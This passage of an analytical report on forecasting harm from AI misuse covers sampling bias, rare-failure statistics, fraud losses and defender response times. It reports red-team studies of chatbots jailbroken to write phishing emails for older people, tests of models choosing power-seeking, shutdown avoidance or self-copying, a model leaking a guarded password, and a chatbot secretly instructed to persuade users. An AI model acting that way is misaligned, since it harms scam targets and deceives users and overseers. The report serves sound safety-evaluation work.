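Reweighting can change a result a lot. Chen, Kalla and Le had to borrow an advert against a $15 minimum wage from the 2025 study, where its effect was 9.7 percentage points. When they reweighted that study's participants to resemble those in their own experiment, the estimate fell to 5.9 points.

The two samples were fairly similar. The newer one had more women (62% instead of 57%), was about a year younger on average and was somewhat more liberal. Liberals may well be harder to turn against a higher minimum wage, so some fall makes sense, but 3.8 points is surprisingly large. For the extra women alone to explain it, the advert would have to work 76 points better on men than on women. Several differences together could explain more, but a few participants with very large weights might also be responsible. The standard error, which measures the typical size of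 chance errors, halved from 1.6 points to 0.8, although reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise. It seems safer to treat 5.9 and 9.7 as a range. The chatbots' effect, at 13.6 points, was larger than either figure.

Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers measured in both samples. The ten they compared included age, race, past vote and views on abortion and guns, but not people's existing views on the minimum wage. This gap matters because an advert can't win over someone who already agrees with it.

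Both samples also came from Prolific, so the adjustment made one group of paid survey-takers resemble another rather than the electorate. If they watch adverts more attentively than other voters of the same age and politics, the weights can't remove that difference. Nor can the weights correct for the test setting, where participants had to stay on the page for 30 seconds.

### Ten sites that misled about the next 101

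Allcott had a rare chance to check whether repeating a test in several places guards against an unusual sample. He used a programme in which the company Opower mails households a letter that compares their energy use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. By early 2013, Opower and 58 American electricity companies had run 111 randomised trials on 8.6 million households.

Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to try to predict the average effect at the other 101, using two methods of adjusting for differences between households.

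| | Cut in electricity use |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.7% |
| Next 101 sites, predicted by reweighting | 1.7% |
| Next 101 sites, predicted by a linear formula | 1.9% |
| Next 101 sites, measured | 1.3% |

The predictions were a third to a half too high, and adjusting for household characteristics didn't help. The linear formula made the forecast worse by raising it. The increase was reasonable, because homes with electric heating had saved more at the first ten sites and were more common at the later ones, but something the data didn't capture reduced savings at the later sites. Across the 101 sites, Allcott found no correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

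The early sites differed because of who agreed to take part. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 electricity companies to sign up the first ten. Companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more eager to join, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Many companies also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and added other households later. For-profit companies tended to join late and have smaller effects.

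Allcott calls this site selection bias. Ten trials are better than one if the differences between sites average out, as they would with randomly chosen sites. If the same kind of site keeps volunteering, more trials make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Before Opower's programme, researchers had tested the idea by hanging notices on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The effects there were three to six times as large as at Opower's first ten sites, though hand delivery may account for some of the difference.

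### Who agrees to a red-team test

Red-team results also depend on which organisations agree to take part, but this bias can make a forecast either too high or too low. An electricity company joins an energy-saving programme because it expects the programme to work on its customers. An employer that lets researchers phish its staff probably takes security seriously, so its staff may be harder to fool than most. The German university in the larger phishing study already required its employees to take phishing training. Testing on staff like these makes a harm forecast too low.

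The choice of attackers can make a red team's estimate of harm too high. Allcott describes two large trials of an operation to clear a neck artery, which admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials, but death rates were higher at hospitals that hadn't taken part. Likewise, a professional red team may get more out of a model than an ordinary criminal would.

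Volunteers are another source of bias, even in the test that comes closest to a population of obvious concern. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, worked with Reuters journalists to recruit 108 older volunteers from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They sent each person one to three phishing emails written by commercial chatbots, 268 in all. Twelve people (11%, 95% interval 6% to 18%) clicked on a link.

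Heiding and Lermen describe these 12 people as "compromised", but the link led straight to a page explaining the study, so nobody could have handed over a password or money. The rate per email was 4.5%. The test also can't show whether older people are easier to fool, because it had no younger comparison group. The university volunteers, who had a 54% click rate, can't fill that role because only their emails were personalised.

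The volunteers are probably not typical of their age group either. Members of a computer club presumably know more about email than most people their age, and people who are isolated or have dementia are unlikely to sign up for a study. Heiding and Lermen add that the volunteers knew the study was about emails and received several within days, which may have made them more cautious. This all suggests that 11% is too low for older people in general, at least for emails that reach their inbox and that they read.

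### The 1% that a panel can miss

Missing a small group matters most when that group suffers most of the harm. Suppose 1% of people fall for a scam 20% of the time and everyone else falls for it 0.1% of the time:

> 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

If the most susceptible 1% of a population of a million account for two-thirds of the victims, a panel that includes nobody from that group can badly underestimate the harm. It would find a rate of 0.1%, so a forecaster would expect 1,000 victims instead of about 3,000. A random panel of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, and the chance is higher if susceptible people are less willing to volunteer.

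Reweighting can't correct for a group the test left out, because the test contains no estimate for that group. The forecaster can still set limits. The true rate is about 0.1% if nobody in the untested 1% of the population would fall for the scam and about 1.1% if all of them would, so this small group leaves the forecast uncertain by a factor of 11.

Susceptible people may also be victims more than once. One of the 12 people who clicked in the test of older volunteers was an 85-year-old retired doctor. He told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, and was saved only because his bank refused to make the payment.

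### Losses by age

Financial losses are concentrated too, and the best data is on differences by age. The figures below come from internet crime complaints in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The averages include complaints from people who lost nothing.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
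| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints and reported 37% of all losses. About 219,000 other complaints did not include an age. Among complaints that mentioned AI, people aged 60 and over filed 14% and reported 39% of the losses. A forecaster who tested a scam on students and assumed losses typical of people in their twenties could underestimate the loss per victim in this older group by a factor of nearly eight.

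Losses are also very uneven within the oldest group. About 6% of its complainants, or 12,444 people, lost more than $100,000 each. Together they must have lost at least $1.2 billion, or 16% of the group's total, and probably much more.

Older people aren't necessarily easier to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects separate fraud reports, in which older adults report losing money less often than younger adults but have a larger typical loss. They may be better at spotting scams or more inclined to report one that failed. Their reported losses rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, an increase the FTC (2025) attributes largely to losses of more than $100,000.

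In the harm chain, age may therefore affect the loss per success more than the chance of success. A forecaster who reweights only the click rate by age would miss most of the difference, so running the whole chain separately for each age group is safer. The age comparison is still rough because nobody knows how many victims never report a crime or whether that number differs by age.

### A few people see and share most false news

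Fake news is even more concentrated than fraud losses. During the 2016 US election, less than 1% of users shared 80% of the fake news on Twitter, according to the University at Buffalo's *On Twitter, ‘supersharers’ spread majority of fake news* (2019). A very small group also consumed most of it.

*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) found the same pattern in data from 2020. Among 664,391 registered voters on the platform, 2,107 people (0.3%) posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. They were 58 years old on average, 17 years above the sample average. They mostly reposted other people's messages, apparently by hand.

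If a red team asked 100 random Twitter users whether they would share an AI-written false story, there would be a 73% chance that the sample included none of the heavy sharers who spread most such stories. The test could then find that almost nobody shares them. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that only 5.2% of the voters they studied followed a heavy sharer directly, but that heavy sharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to the average follower.

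Concentrated exposure doesn't always make a forecast too low. It depends on whether the people who see the content are also the people it affects most:

> average of (reach × effect) = average reach × average effect + covariance of reach and effect

The covariance between exposure and effect is positive if people who are more exposed also tend to be more affected, and negative if they tend to be less affected. It is likely to be positive for fraud, because criminals look for people who will pay. It may be negative for political falsehoods, because people who see a lot of them probably already agree with them.

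For example, suppose 10% of people have an 80% chance of seeing a false story that would shift their views by 1 point. The other 90% have a 5% chance of seeing it, but it would shift their views by 5 points. Multiplying the average reach (12.5%) by the average effect (4.6 points) gives an estimate of nearly 0.6 points per person. The true figure is about 0.3, because the story mostly reaches the people whose views it shifts least.

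### When attackers choose the sample

Reweighting normally uses each group's share of the population, but an attacker who selects targets changes each group's share of the people exposed. The table shows this effect for the scam that works 20% of the time on 1% of people and 0.1% of the time on everyone else, in a population of a million. The forecast comes from a panel that included none of the 1%.

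| People who receive the scam | Forecast victims | Actual victims |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people at random | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 people from a list on which 20% are susceptible | 10 | 408 |
| The 10,000 susceptible people | 10 | 2,000 |
| All one million people | 1,000 | 2,990 |

The forecast is too low by a factor of 3 when the attacker doesn't select targets, 41 with a fairly good list and 200 with a perfect one. But selection matters less as each attempt takes fewer resources. An attacker who can contact everyone will reach all the susceptible people, so population shares become the right weights again. Selection still matters when each attempt takes a lot of time or money, as in a romance scam that lasts months.

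A forecaster who knew the mix of people on the attacker's list could use those shares in the formula instead. That works if attackers choose targets by characteristics the testers also measured, such as age, but attackers can use better predictors. The FBI received 10,516 complaints in 2025 about recovery scams, in which fraudsters offer to get back money that people have lost, often to an earlier scam. Having paid one fraudster is probably a much better sign than age that someone will pay another. The 70-year-olds on a list of past victims are therefore likely to be more susceptible than those in a test, and weighting by age can't correct for that.

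Selection also affects forecasts based on the first real attacks. Opower's partners often started with the households most likely to respond, and the average effect fell as they expanded. A gang that starts with its most promising targets should see the same decline, so a forecast based on its early success rate would be too high for later attempts, even if its total number of victims kept growing.

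## Allow for rare failures that a small test cannot show

A panel of 100 volunteers can miss the few people who would fall for a scam, and a test of 1,000 requests can miss the few that would get a harmful answer from a model. Even when a model refuses all 1,000 requests, its true failure rate is rarely zero, so the forecaster still needs to estimate it.

### What a test with no failures allows

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests and each request is an independent draw. The chance that n requests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

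> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. After 1,000 requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.3%, which would mean up to 30,000 failures in 10 million similar requests.

The true number could also be zero. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of these side effects look more common than they are. A forecaster who treats 30,000 as the expected number of failures makes the same mistake.

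*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. In a chatbot test, thoroughness depends on the judge that scores the responses. If the judge catches only half of the harmful ones, the upper bound doubles to 0.6%, or 60,000 failures.

By the same rule, testers who send 3/p requests have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs at rate p. OpenAI had its models write new replies in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. A test of that size would probably catch a failure that happens about once in 33,000 replies. At that rate, the model would fail about 300 times in 10 million replies.

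### How much a clean result should change a forecast

Kaur calculates how far a clean result should move someone who is choosing between two failure rates, one twice the other. The example uses 520 prompts, the size of a popular public test set called AdvBench. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a model that fails half as often has a 77% chance. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

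> [(1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ = (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

The forecaster multiplies the odds of the higher rate by this ratio. Someone who started at 50% should now give the higher rate a 44% chance, so the test has barely helped. The same calculation gives very different answers for other failure rates:

| Rates compared | Chance of the higher rate after no failures in 520 | After one failure in 520 |
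|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 requests, so a clean result is strong evidence against that rate, and even a single failure is evidence for a lower one. When failures are rarer than about one in 750, a single failure is more informative than a clean result.

A tester may want to know whether a model fails on 1% of prompts or on half that many. Cutting the odds of the higher rate tenfold takes 458 prompts without a failure. If the higher rate is one in 10,000, it takes 46,049. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

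These figures assume independent prompts. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. A standard correction is:

> effective number of prompts = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide. A hundred messages to a model count as one trial if each builds on the last reply.

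One such trial can still provide a lot of evidence. In an invented example, Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being unsafe should lower that estimate to 10%. The same change would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. But testers can know the 90% figure only if they have tried the campaign on models known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report doing this.

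The upper bound also covers only requests like the ones tested. Kaur compared the prompts in two public test sets against 9,089 messages from ordinary chatbot users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Attackers' requests may be closer to the test prompts, but there is no large public collection of such requests to check this against.

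### Forecasting from near misses

A model that refuses 1,000 requests may have come much closer to answering some than others. Jones and colleagues use these near misses to forecast what will happen with many more requests:

1. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. They can sample many responses to the query or, for one fixed sentence, calculate the probability directly from the model.
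2. They keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line: ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. They extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, which is −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under this theory, the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume they follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line approximately straight.

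In practice, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose that the highest probability is typically one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. The logarithm (base 10) has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast repeats that step:

| Queries | Logarithm | Highest probability |
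|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, they measured whether Claude models would give information about making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using 100,000 computer-written queries for each. For misaligned actions, they asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, while varying its system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's role. Neither test involved fraud or persuasion.

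They compared their forecasts with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows both methods' average errors as factors, so 50 means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Extending the line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest probability for any query | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 20 | 320 |
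| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts that cause one | 11 | 13,000 |

Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72%.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be extremely small, so a 50-fold error may not matter much. A smaller, more realistic test sampled whole responses and checked for a keyword. Its forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, but its forecasts of whether that probability would exceed 50% were right just 75% of the time.

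The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. A billion requests would be a million times as many as a 1,000-query test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but they lacked the resources to check. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so their results don't show what happens when users start asking for different things.

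### When the line points too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that, on average, the method predicts too much failure for almost any test size a developer would choose. For a safety decision, this is better than predicting too little. They traced the bias to fitting a line to the top few scores in a small sample, and it would exist even if the true line were perfectly straight.

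The method can greatly underestimate failures when the test misses a rare type of query on which the model is highly vulnerable. Schwarzer and Niekum built this situation into a simulated navigation task, where about one layout in 670 was full of traps. A test of 100 layouts has an 86% chance of including none of these, while 2,000 layouts would include about three. If the test includes none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary layouts, so the line fitted to them does not account for the traps.

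They found the same problem with a small language model told to keep a password secret. In one illustration, they forecast that the highest chance of a leak would be about 35%, but it was actually about 93%. They then trained the model so that its failures followed the line more closely, which reduced the forecast error. This has worked only in small experiments with artificial rare cases. In real WildChat conversations, the shape of the curve varied greatly with what they measured and how many conversations they used, so no single correction would suit every forecast.

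A red-team demonstration can help here, because the testers look for the rare type of request. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a certain trick, and the model fails on half of those. A random test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing the trick. A red team that knows about it will measure a 50% failure rate, and a forecaster who applies that rate to 10 million requests will predict 5 million failures. The correct number is 500, because only 1,000 of the requests use the trick. The demonstration provides the failure rate for one type of request, and the forecaster has to find out how common that type is.

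Developers can estimate failure rates from real use. Williams and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model before its release and counted the failures. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predicted direction was correct 92% of the time.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because many of the rates hardly changed between models. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. Past conversations also can't include tricks that nobody has tried yet.

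Some failures are ones nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw new failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

### Newer ways to measure rare failures

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasting when failures will appear at scale from directly estimating how likely one particular failure is. Better direct estimates would also improve the forecasts, since Jones and colleagues have to start from the probability that each query produces a failure.

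Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking a single response to each request can miss harmful ones. They put 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B. Its most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Some of these requests may have been counted by mistake, since the judge only had to wrongly flag one response in 10,000.

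To avoid so much sampling, they used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model, sampled from that, and gave each harmful response a weight:

> weight = probability of the response from the real model ÷ its probability from the unsafe version

A harmful response that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the real model counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The average weight, counting safe responses as zero, estimates the real model's failure rate. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

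Other researchers have since tried different shortcuts:

- Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe version in varying proportions. They measure how often the blends comply with harmful requests and extend the trend to the original model.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, need no second model. They pause partly written responses, make extra copies of those that seem to be heading towards harm, and reduce the weight of each copy to compensate.
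- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often and then reweight its responses.

| Method | Saving over plain sampling | Rarest events tested |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 10–20 times | around 1 in 10,000 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | up to 30 times | around 1 in 100,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | about 2 times in one test | around 1 in 100,000 |
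| Yang and colleagues | over 800 times on average | 1 in a billion |

The savings aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues' figure is for events rarer than one in 10 million, where plain sampling is impractical. Those events were particular words appearing in a text, not harmful advice. Pernice and Aranguri measured how well they could tell requests that would eventually succeed from those that would not.

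*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* goes further, using 8 million responses to study outputs with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Nobody can confirm such a figure by plain sampling. When Yang and colleagues tried the same approach on events with known probabilities, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000.

All of these methods require access to a model's inner workings or its exact word probabilities. A developer has that access, but an outside tester of a commercial chatbot usually does not.

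Even a precise estimate applies to only one wording. Angell and colleagues rewrote each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the rewording most likely to get one. They also used a random 30% of the rewritten requests to accurately predict the worst results among the rest, but this was a fairly easy test because nearly every request would have had versions in both groups.

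The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. When Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, the true rate rose from one in 23,000 to one in 3,500. By reusing their existing samples, they estimated the new rate to within 14%. Two earlier methods, including Angell and colleagues', gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

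### From harmful outputs to harm

In one of their requests, Angell and colleagues ask a model how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. If the model answers, the judge records a harmful output, but nobody has received an email yet. Kaur compares this with medical trials that measure a stand-in for the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. The stand-in is useful only if it predicts the real outcome in the people concerned.

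For fraud, a forecast of outputs helps to estimate the number of attempts, the first term of the harm chain:

> attempts = requests × failure rate × share of outputs that someone uses × people targeted with each

Take the 30,000 harmful outputs allowed by a clean test of 1,000 requests, and suppose they are all fraudulent emails. The other figures are invented:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful outputs (upper bound) | 30,000 |
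| Outputs used in a real fraud (2%) | 600 |
| People targeted (1,000 per output) | 600,000 |
| People reached (10%) | 60,000 |
| People who pay (1%) | 600 |
| Money lost ($500 each) | $300,000 |

If the fraudsters could have persuaded 0.8% of readers to pay with emails they wrote themselves, they would have taken $240,000 anyway. The added harm is then $60,000, or $2 per harmful output.

For this calculation, the forecaster needs the expected number of harmful outputs. The chance of at least one is a poor substitute because it quickly approaches 100% as requests increase. Over 10 million requests, a model that fails once in a million requests would produce about ten harmful outputs, and one that fails once in 1,000 would produce about 10,000, but both are practically certain to produce at least one. The chance of at least one is the right measure only when a single output could cause a catastrophe.

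The number of people targeted per output is also uncertain, since a fraudster can send the same email to a million people. If a fraudster did this with one of the 600 outputs, it would account for more attempts than the other 599 combined. Halving the model's failure rate might then make little difference to the total harm.

A low failure rate also does not stop an attacker who keeps asking, but it does raise the price of getting a harmful output. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests, a fraudster needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of success, by the rule of three. At a tenth of a cent per request, that costs $3. If the model failed once in a billion requests, the same chance would cost $3 million.

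The damage from each failure can also vary greatly. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the economic cost of failures may have more extreme values than anything they measured. If one failure in 10,000 causes most of the damage, an average based on the first few hundred failures will usually be far too low.

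## Allow for defenders who respond, and attackers who respond to them

Testers often switch off defences to see how people react to an attack. In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, sent simulated phishing emails to its staff and set its email system, Microsoft Office 365, to let them through. In two months of the test, the setting was wrong for one group of employees, and Office 365 quarantined nearly all of their test emails. Ho, Mirian and colleagues excluded those results from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* because they were studying the employees. Someone forecasting real harm would want to know how many emails were quarantined as well as how many employees clicked.

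A forecaster needs to separate defences that the testers left out from defences that nobody has built yet. Office 365's filter would work from the first day of a real attack, so its effect belongs in the estimate of reach. If a bank adds a check after an AI-written scam robs its customers, the check can reduce only later losses. A forecaster who also treated the Office 365 filter as a later response would count it twice.

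*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. It calls a measure avoidance if it makes the harmful use harder or riskier, defence if it makes the attack less likely to succeed, and remedy if it limits the damage afterwards. A company facing phishing could keep its staff's contact details private (avoidance), warn staff about suspicious emails (defence) and store false documents among the real ones so that thieves can't rely on what they steal (remedy).

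Different defenders affect different parts of the harm chain:

| Who responds | What they can do | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Refuse requests, close accounts | Attempts |
| Police | Arrest attackers, seize equipment | Attempts |
| Email and social platforms | Filter messages, remove fake accounts | Reach |
| Targets | Ignore the message, check with someone, leave the platform | Effect per person reached |
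| Banks | Delay, refuse or reverse payments | Loss per success |

### What a delay costs

The harm done before a response depends on how fast the attack grows and how long defenders take. The harm done afterwards depends on how much of the attack still gets through. In a simple model, the attack grows by the same factor every week until defenders respond, and then stops growing:

> harm before the response = v × (Gᵀ − 1) ÷ (G − 1)
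>
> harm after the response = q × v × Gᵀ⁻¹ × (W − T)

Here v is the number of victims in the first week, G is the weekly growth factor, T is the number of weeks before the response, q is the share of the attack that still gets through, and W is the number of weeks in the forecast.

Suppose an attack has 100 victims in its first week and doubles every week. Defenders respond after four weeks, and 10% of the attack still gets through. The table shows the number of victims over 12 weeks, and what happens when one of these figures doubles:

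| | Before the response | After the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1,500 | 640 | 2,140 |
| Share getting through doubles to 20% | 1,500 | 1,280 | 2,780 |
| Initial success rate doubles | 3,000 | 1,280 | 4,280 |
| Delay doubles to eight weeks | 25,500 | 5,120 | 30,620 |

Doubling the success rate doubles the total harm, but doubling the delay multiplies it by 14. Doubling the delay multiplies the harm before the response by Gᵀ + 1, which is 17 in this example and more than two whenever the attack is growing. If the attack stayed at 100 victims a week, doubling the delay would raise the total from 480 to 840, while doubling the success rate would raise it to 960. A red-team demonstration can help estimate the success rate, but it provides no information about how fast criminals will copy the method or how soon anyone will stop them.

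Real attacks can't keep doubling, because attackers run out of targets, staff or bank accounts to receive the money. The figures in the model also affect one another. A more successful scam may grow faster because gangs reinvest the proceeds, but it produces more complaints, which may bring an earlier response.

### Nine hours too late

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly defenders responded to phishing websites that imitated one large financial company between October 2018 and September 2019. Many of the pages loaded images or other files from the real company, so the company could see when someone visited those pages. The researchers recorded 4.8 million visits by people whose devices the company recognised.

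| Stage of an average attack | Result |
|---|---|
| First victim's visit to detection | Almost 9 hours, by which time 63% of victims had visited |
| One hour after detection | Site 72% as effective as before, because of browser warnings |
| Two hours after detection | 44% as effective |
| Seven hours after detection | Less than 10% as effective |
| Last victim's visit | About 12 hours after detection |

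Browser warnings worked well once they appeared, so showing them earlier would have helped more than improving them. Even if every browser had blocked each site at the moment of detection, the blocks would have come too late for 63% of the victims.

The company had more time to protect the money. Fraudulent transactions came an average of 5.2 days after the victim visited the fake site, although the fastest came within an hour. A company that knows which customers have visited a fake site can therefore secure many of their accounts before attackers use them. Oest and colleagues' system helped protect tens of thousands of accounts this way. A forecaster who assumed that the defence had failed once a victim typed in a password would overestimate the losses.

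These delays apply to new websites that use a familiar method. Defenders already had browser warnings and only had to add another address to the list. A new kind of attack may require a product or law that doesn't exist yet, so the delay could be months or years. The figures are also old, and both sides may be faster now.

### Filters for spam and for AI-written emails

Email filters have long worked well against mass spam such as the Storm network's pharmacy adverts. But Ho and colleagues point out that, after 20 years of research on filtering, phishing was still the largest source of breaches in a 2023 IBM study, at 16%. The university filter that Czybik and colleagues tested missed almost all of their phishing emails. Storm sent the same adverts hundreds of millions of times, while an AI system can write a different email to each person, which probably gives a filter less to recognise.

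AI may also help catch these emails. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to rate how suspicious 381 emails were. Of these, 363 were phishing emails, most written by AI, and 18 were legitimate. Claude caught 353 of the phishing emails (97.25%) and flagged none of the legitimate ones. All ten that it missed were everyday phishing emails, not personalised ones. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged two legitimate ones.

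If Claude's result held in practice, only one phishing email in 36 would reach an inbox. An attacker who pays four cents per email would then pay about $1.45 per delivered email. Under Heiding and colleagues' middle assumption about how many clicks lead to money, a delivered email would earn about $1.73 at the smaller phishing study's 54% click rate, or 32 cents at the larger study's 10%. Before labour costs, the filter would make the attack barely profitable at the higher click rate and clearly unprofitable at the lower one.

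There are two reasons to expect worse results in practice. Nobody had written the test emails to get past Claude, whereas a real attacker could try different versions against a detector before sending any. The test also included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. Claude flagged none of them, but the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 15%, and no office could use a filter that blocked 15% of its legitimate emails. Even a 1% rate could be too high. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, a filter with that rate would block about ten legitimate emails for every phishing email it caught.

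Screening also costs $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails. If each phishing email that gets through costs its victims $1.73 on average, screening breaks even when about two to five of every 1,000 emails are phishing. If the average loss is 32 cents, it breaks even at about 10 to 29. An organisation could reduce the cost by using a cheap filter first and sending only doubtful emails to the AI model. Heiding and colleagues estimate that most of the models they considered would already save more than they cost, but they expect attackers to benefit sooner, because defenders have to change their systems and policies and persuade people to trust the filter.

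### Training that hardly helped

Ho and colleagues' trial shows that a sensible defence can help less than expected. A hospital system randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent everyone one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Clicking the link led to a training page in four of the groups and an error message in the control group.

Across the ten emails in the trial, training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, from just under 14% to about 12%. The choice of email made a far bigger difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An attacker who switched from the first email to the second would raise the click rate by 29 percentage points, 17 times the reduction from training.

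Earlier laboratory studies found larger benefits, but their volunteers completed the training, which took 15 minutes in one study. At the hospital system, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson were later 19% less likely to click than those who received one but didn't finish it, though some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to finish lessons. Employees also take a separate security course every year, and having taken it recently made no detectable difference.

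A trial of a defence can therefore mislead in the same way as a demonstration of an attack. A forecaster who relied on the laboratory studies to estimate the benefit of training would expect too little harm. A single round of emails would also have understated how many people a persistent attacker could fool. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

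### How users reacted to covert persuasion

People can also defend themselves by leaving a service they distrust. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, users of the chatbot with secret instructions rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and 0.13 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Each difference was between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

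People's behavior changed less than their stated views. The group with the secretly biased chatbot sent an average of four fewer messages per person than the control group (95% interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more) and reported about as much trust in the platform. But the researchers were paying everyone to keep chatting, so few people had a reason to leave. In an ordinary market, users could switch to a competitor at no cost.

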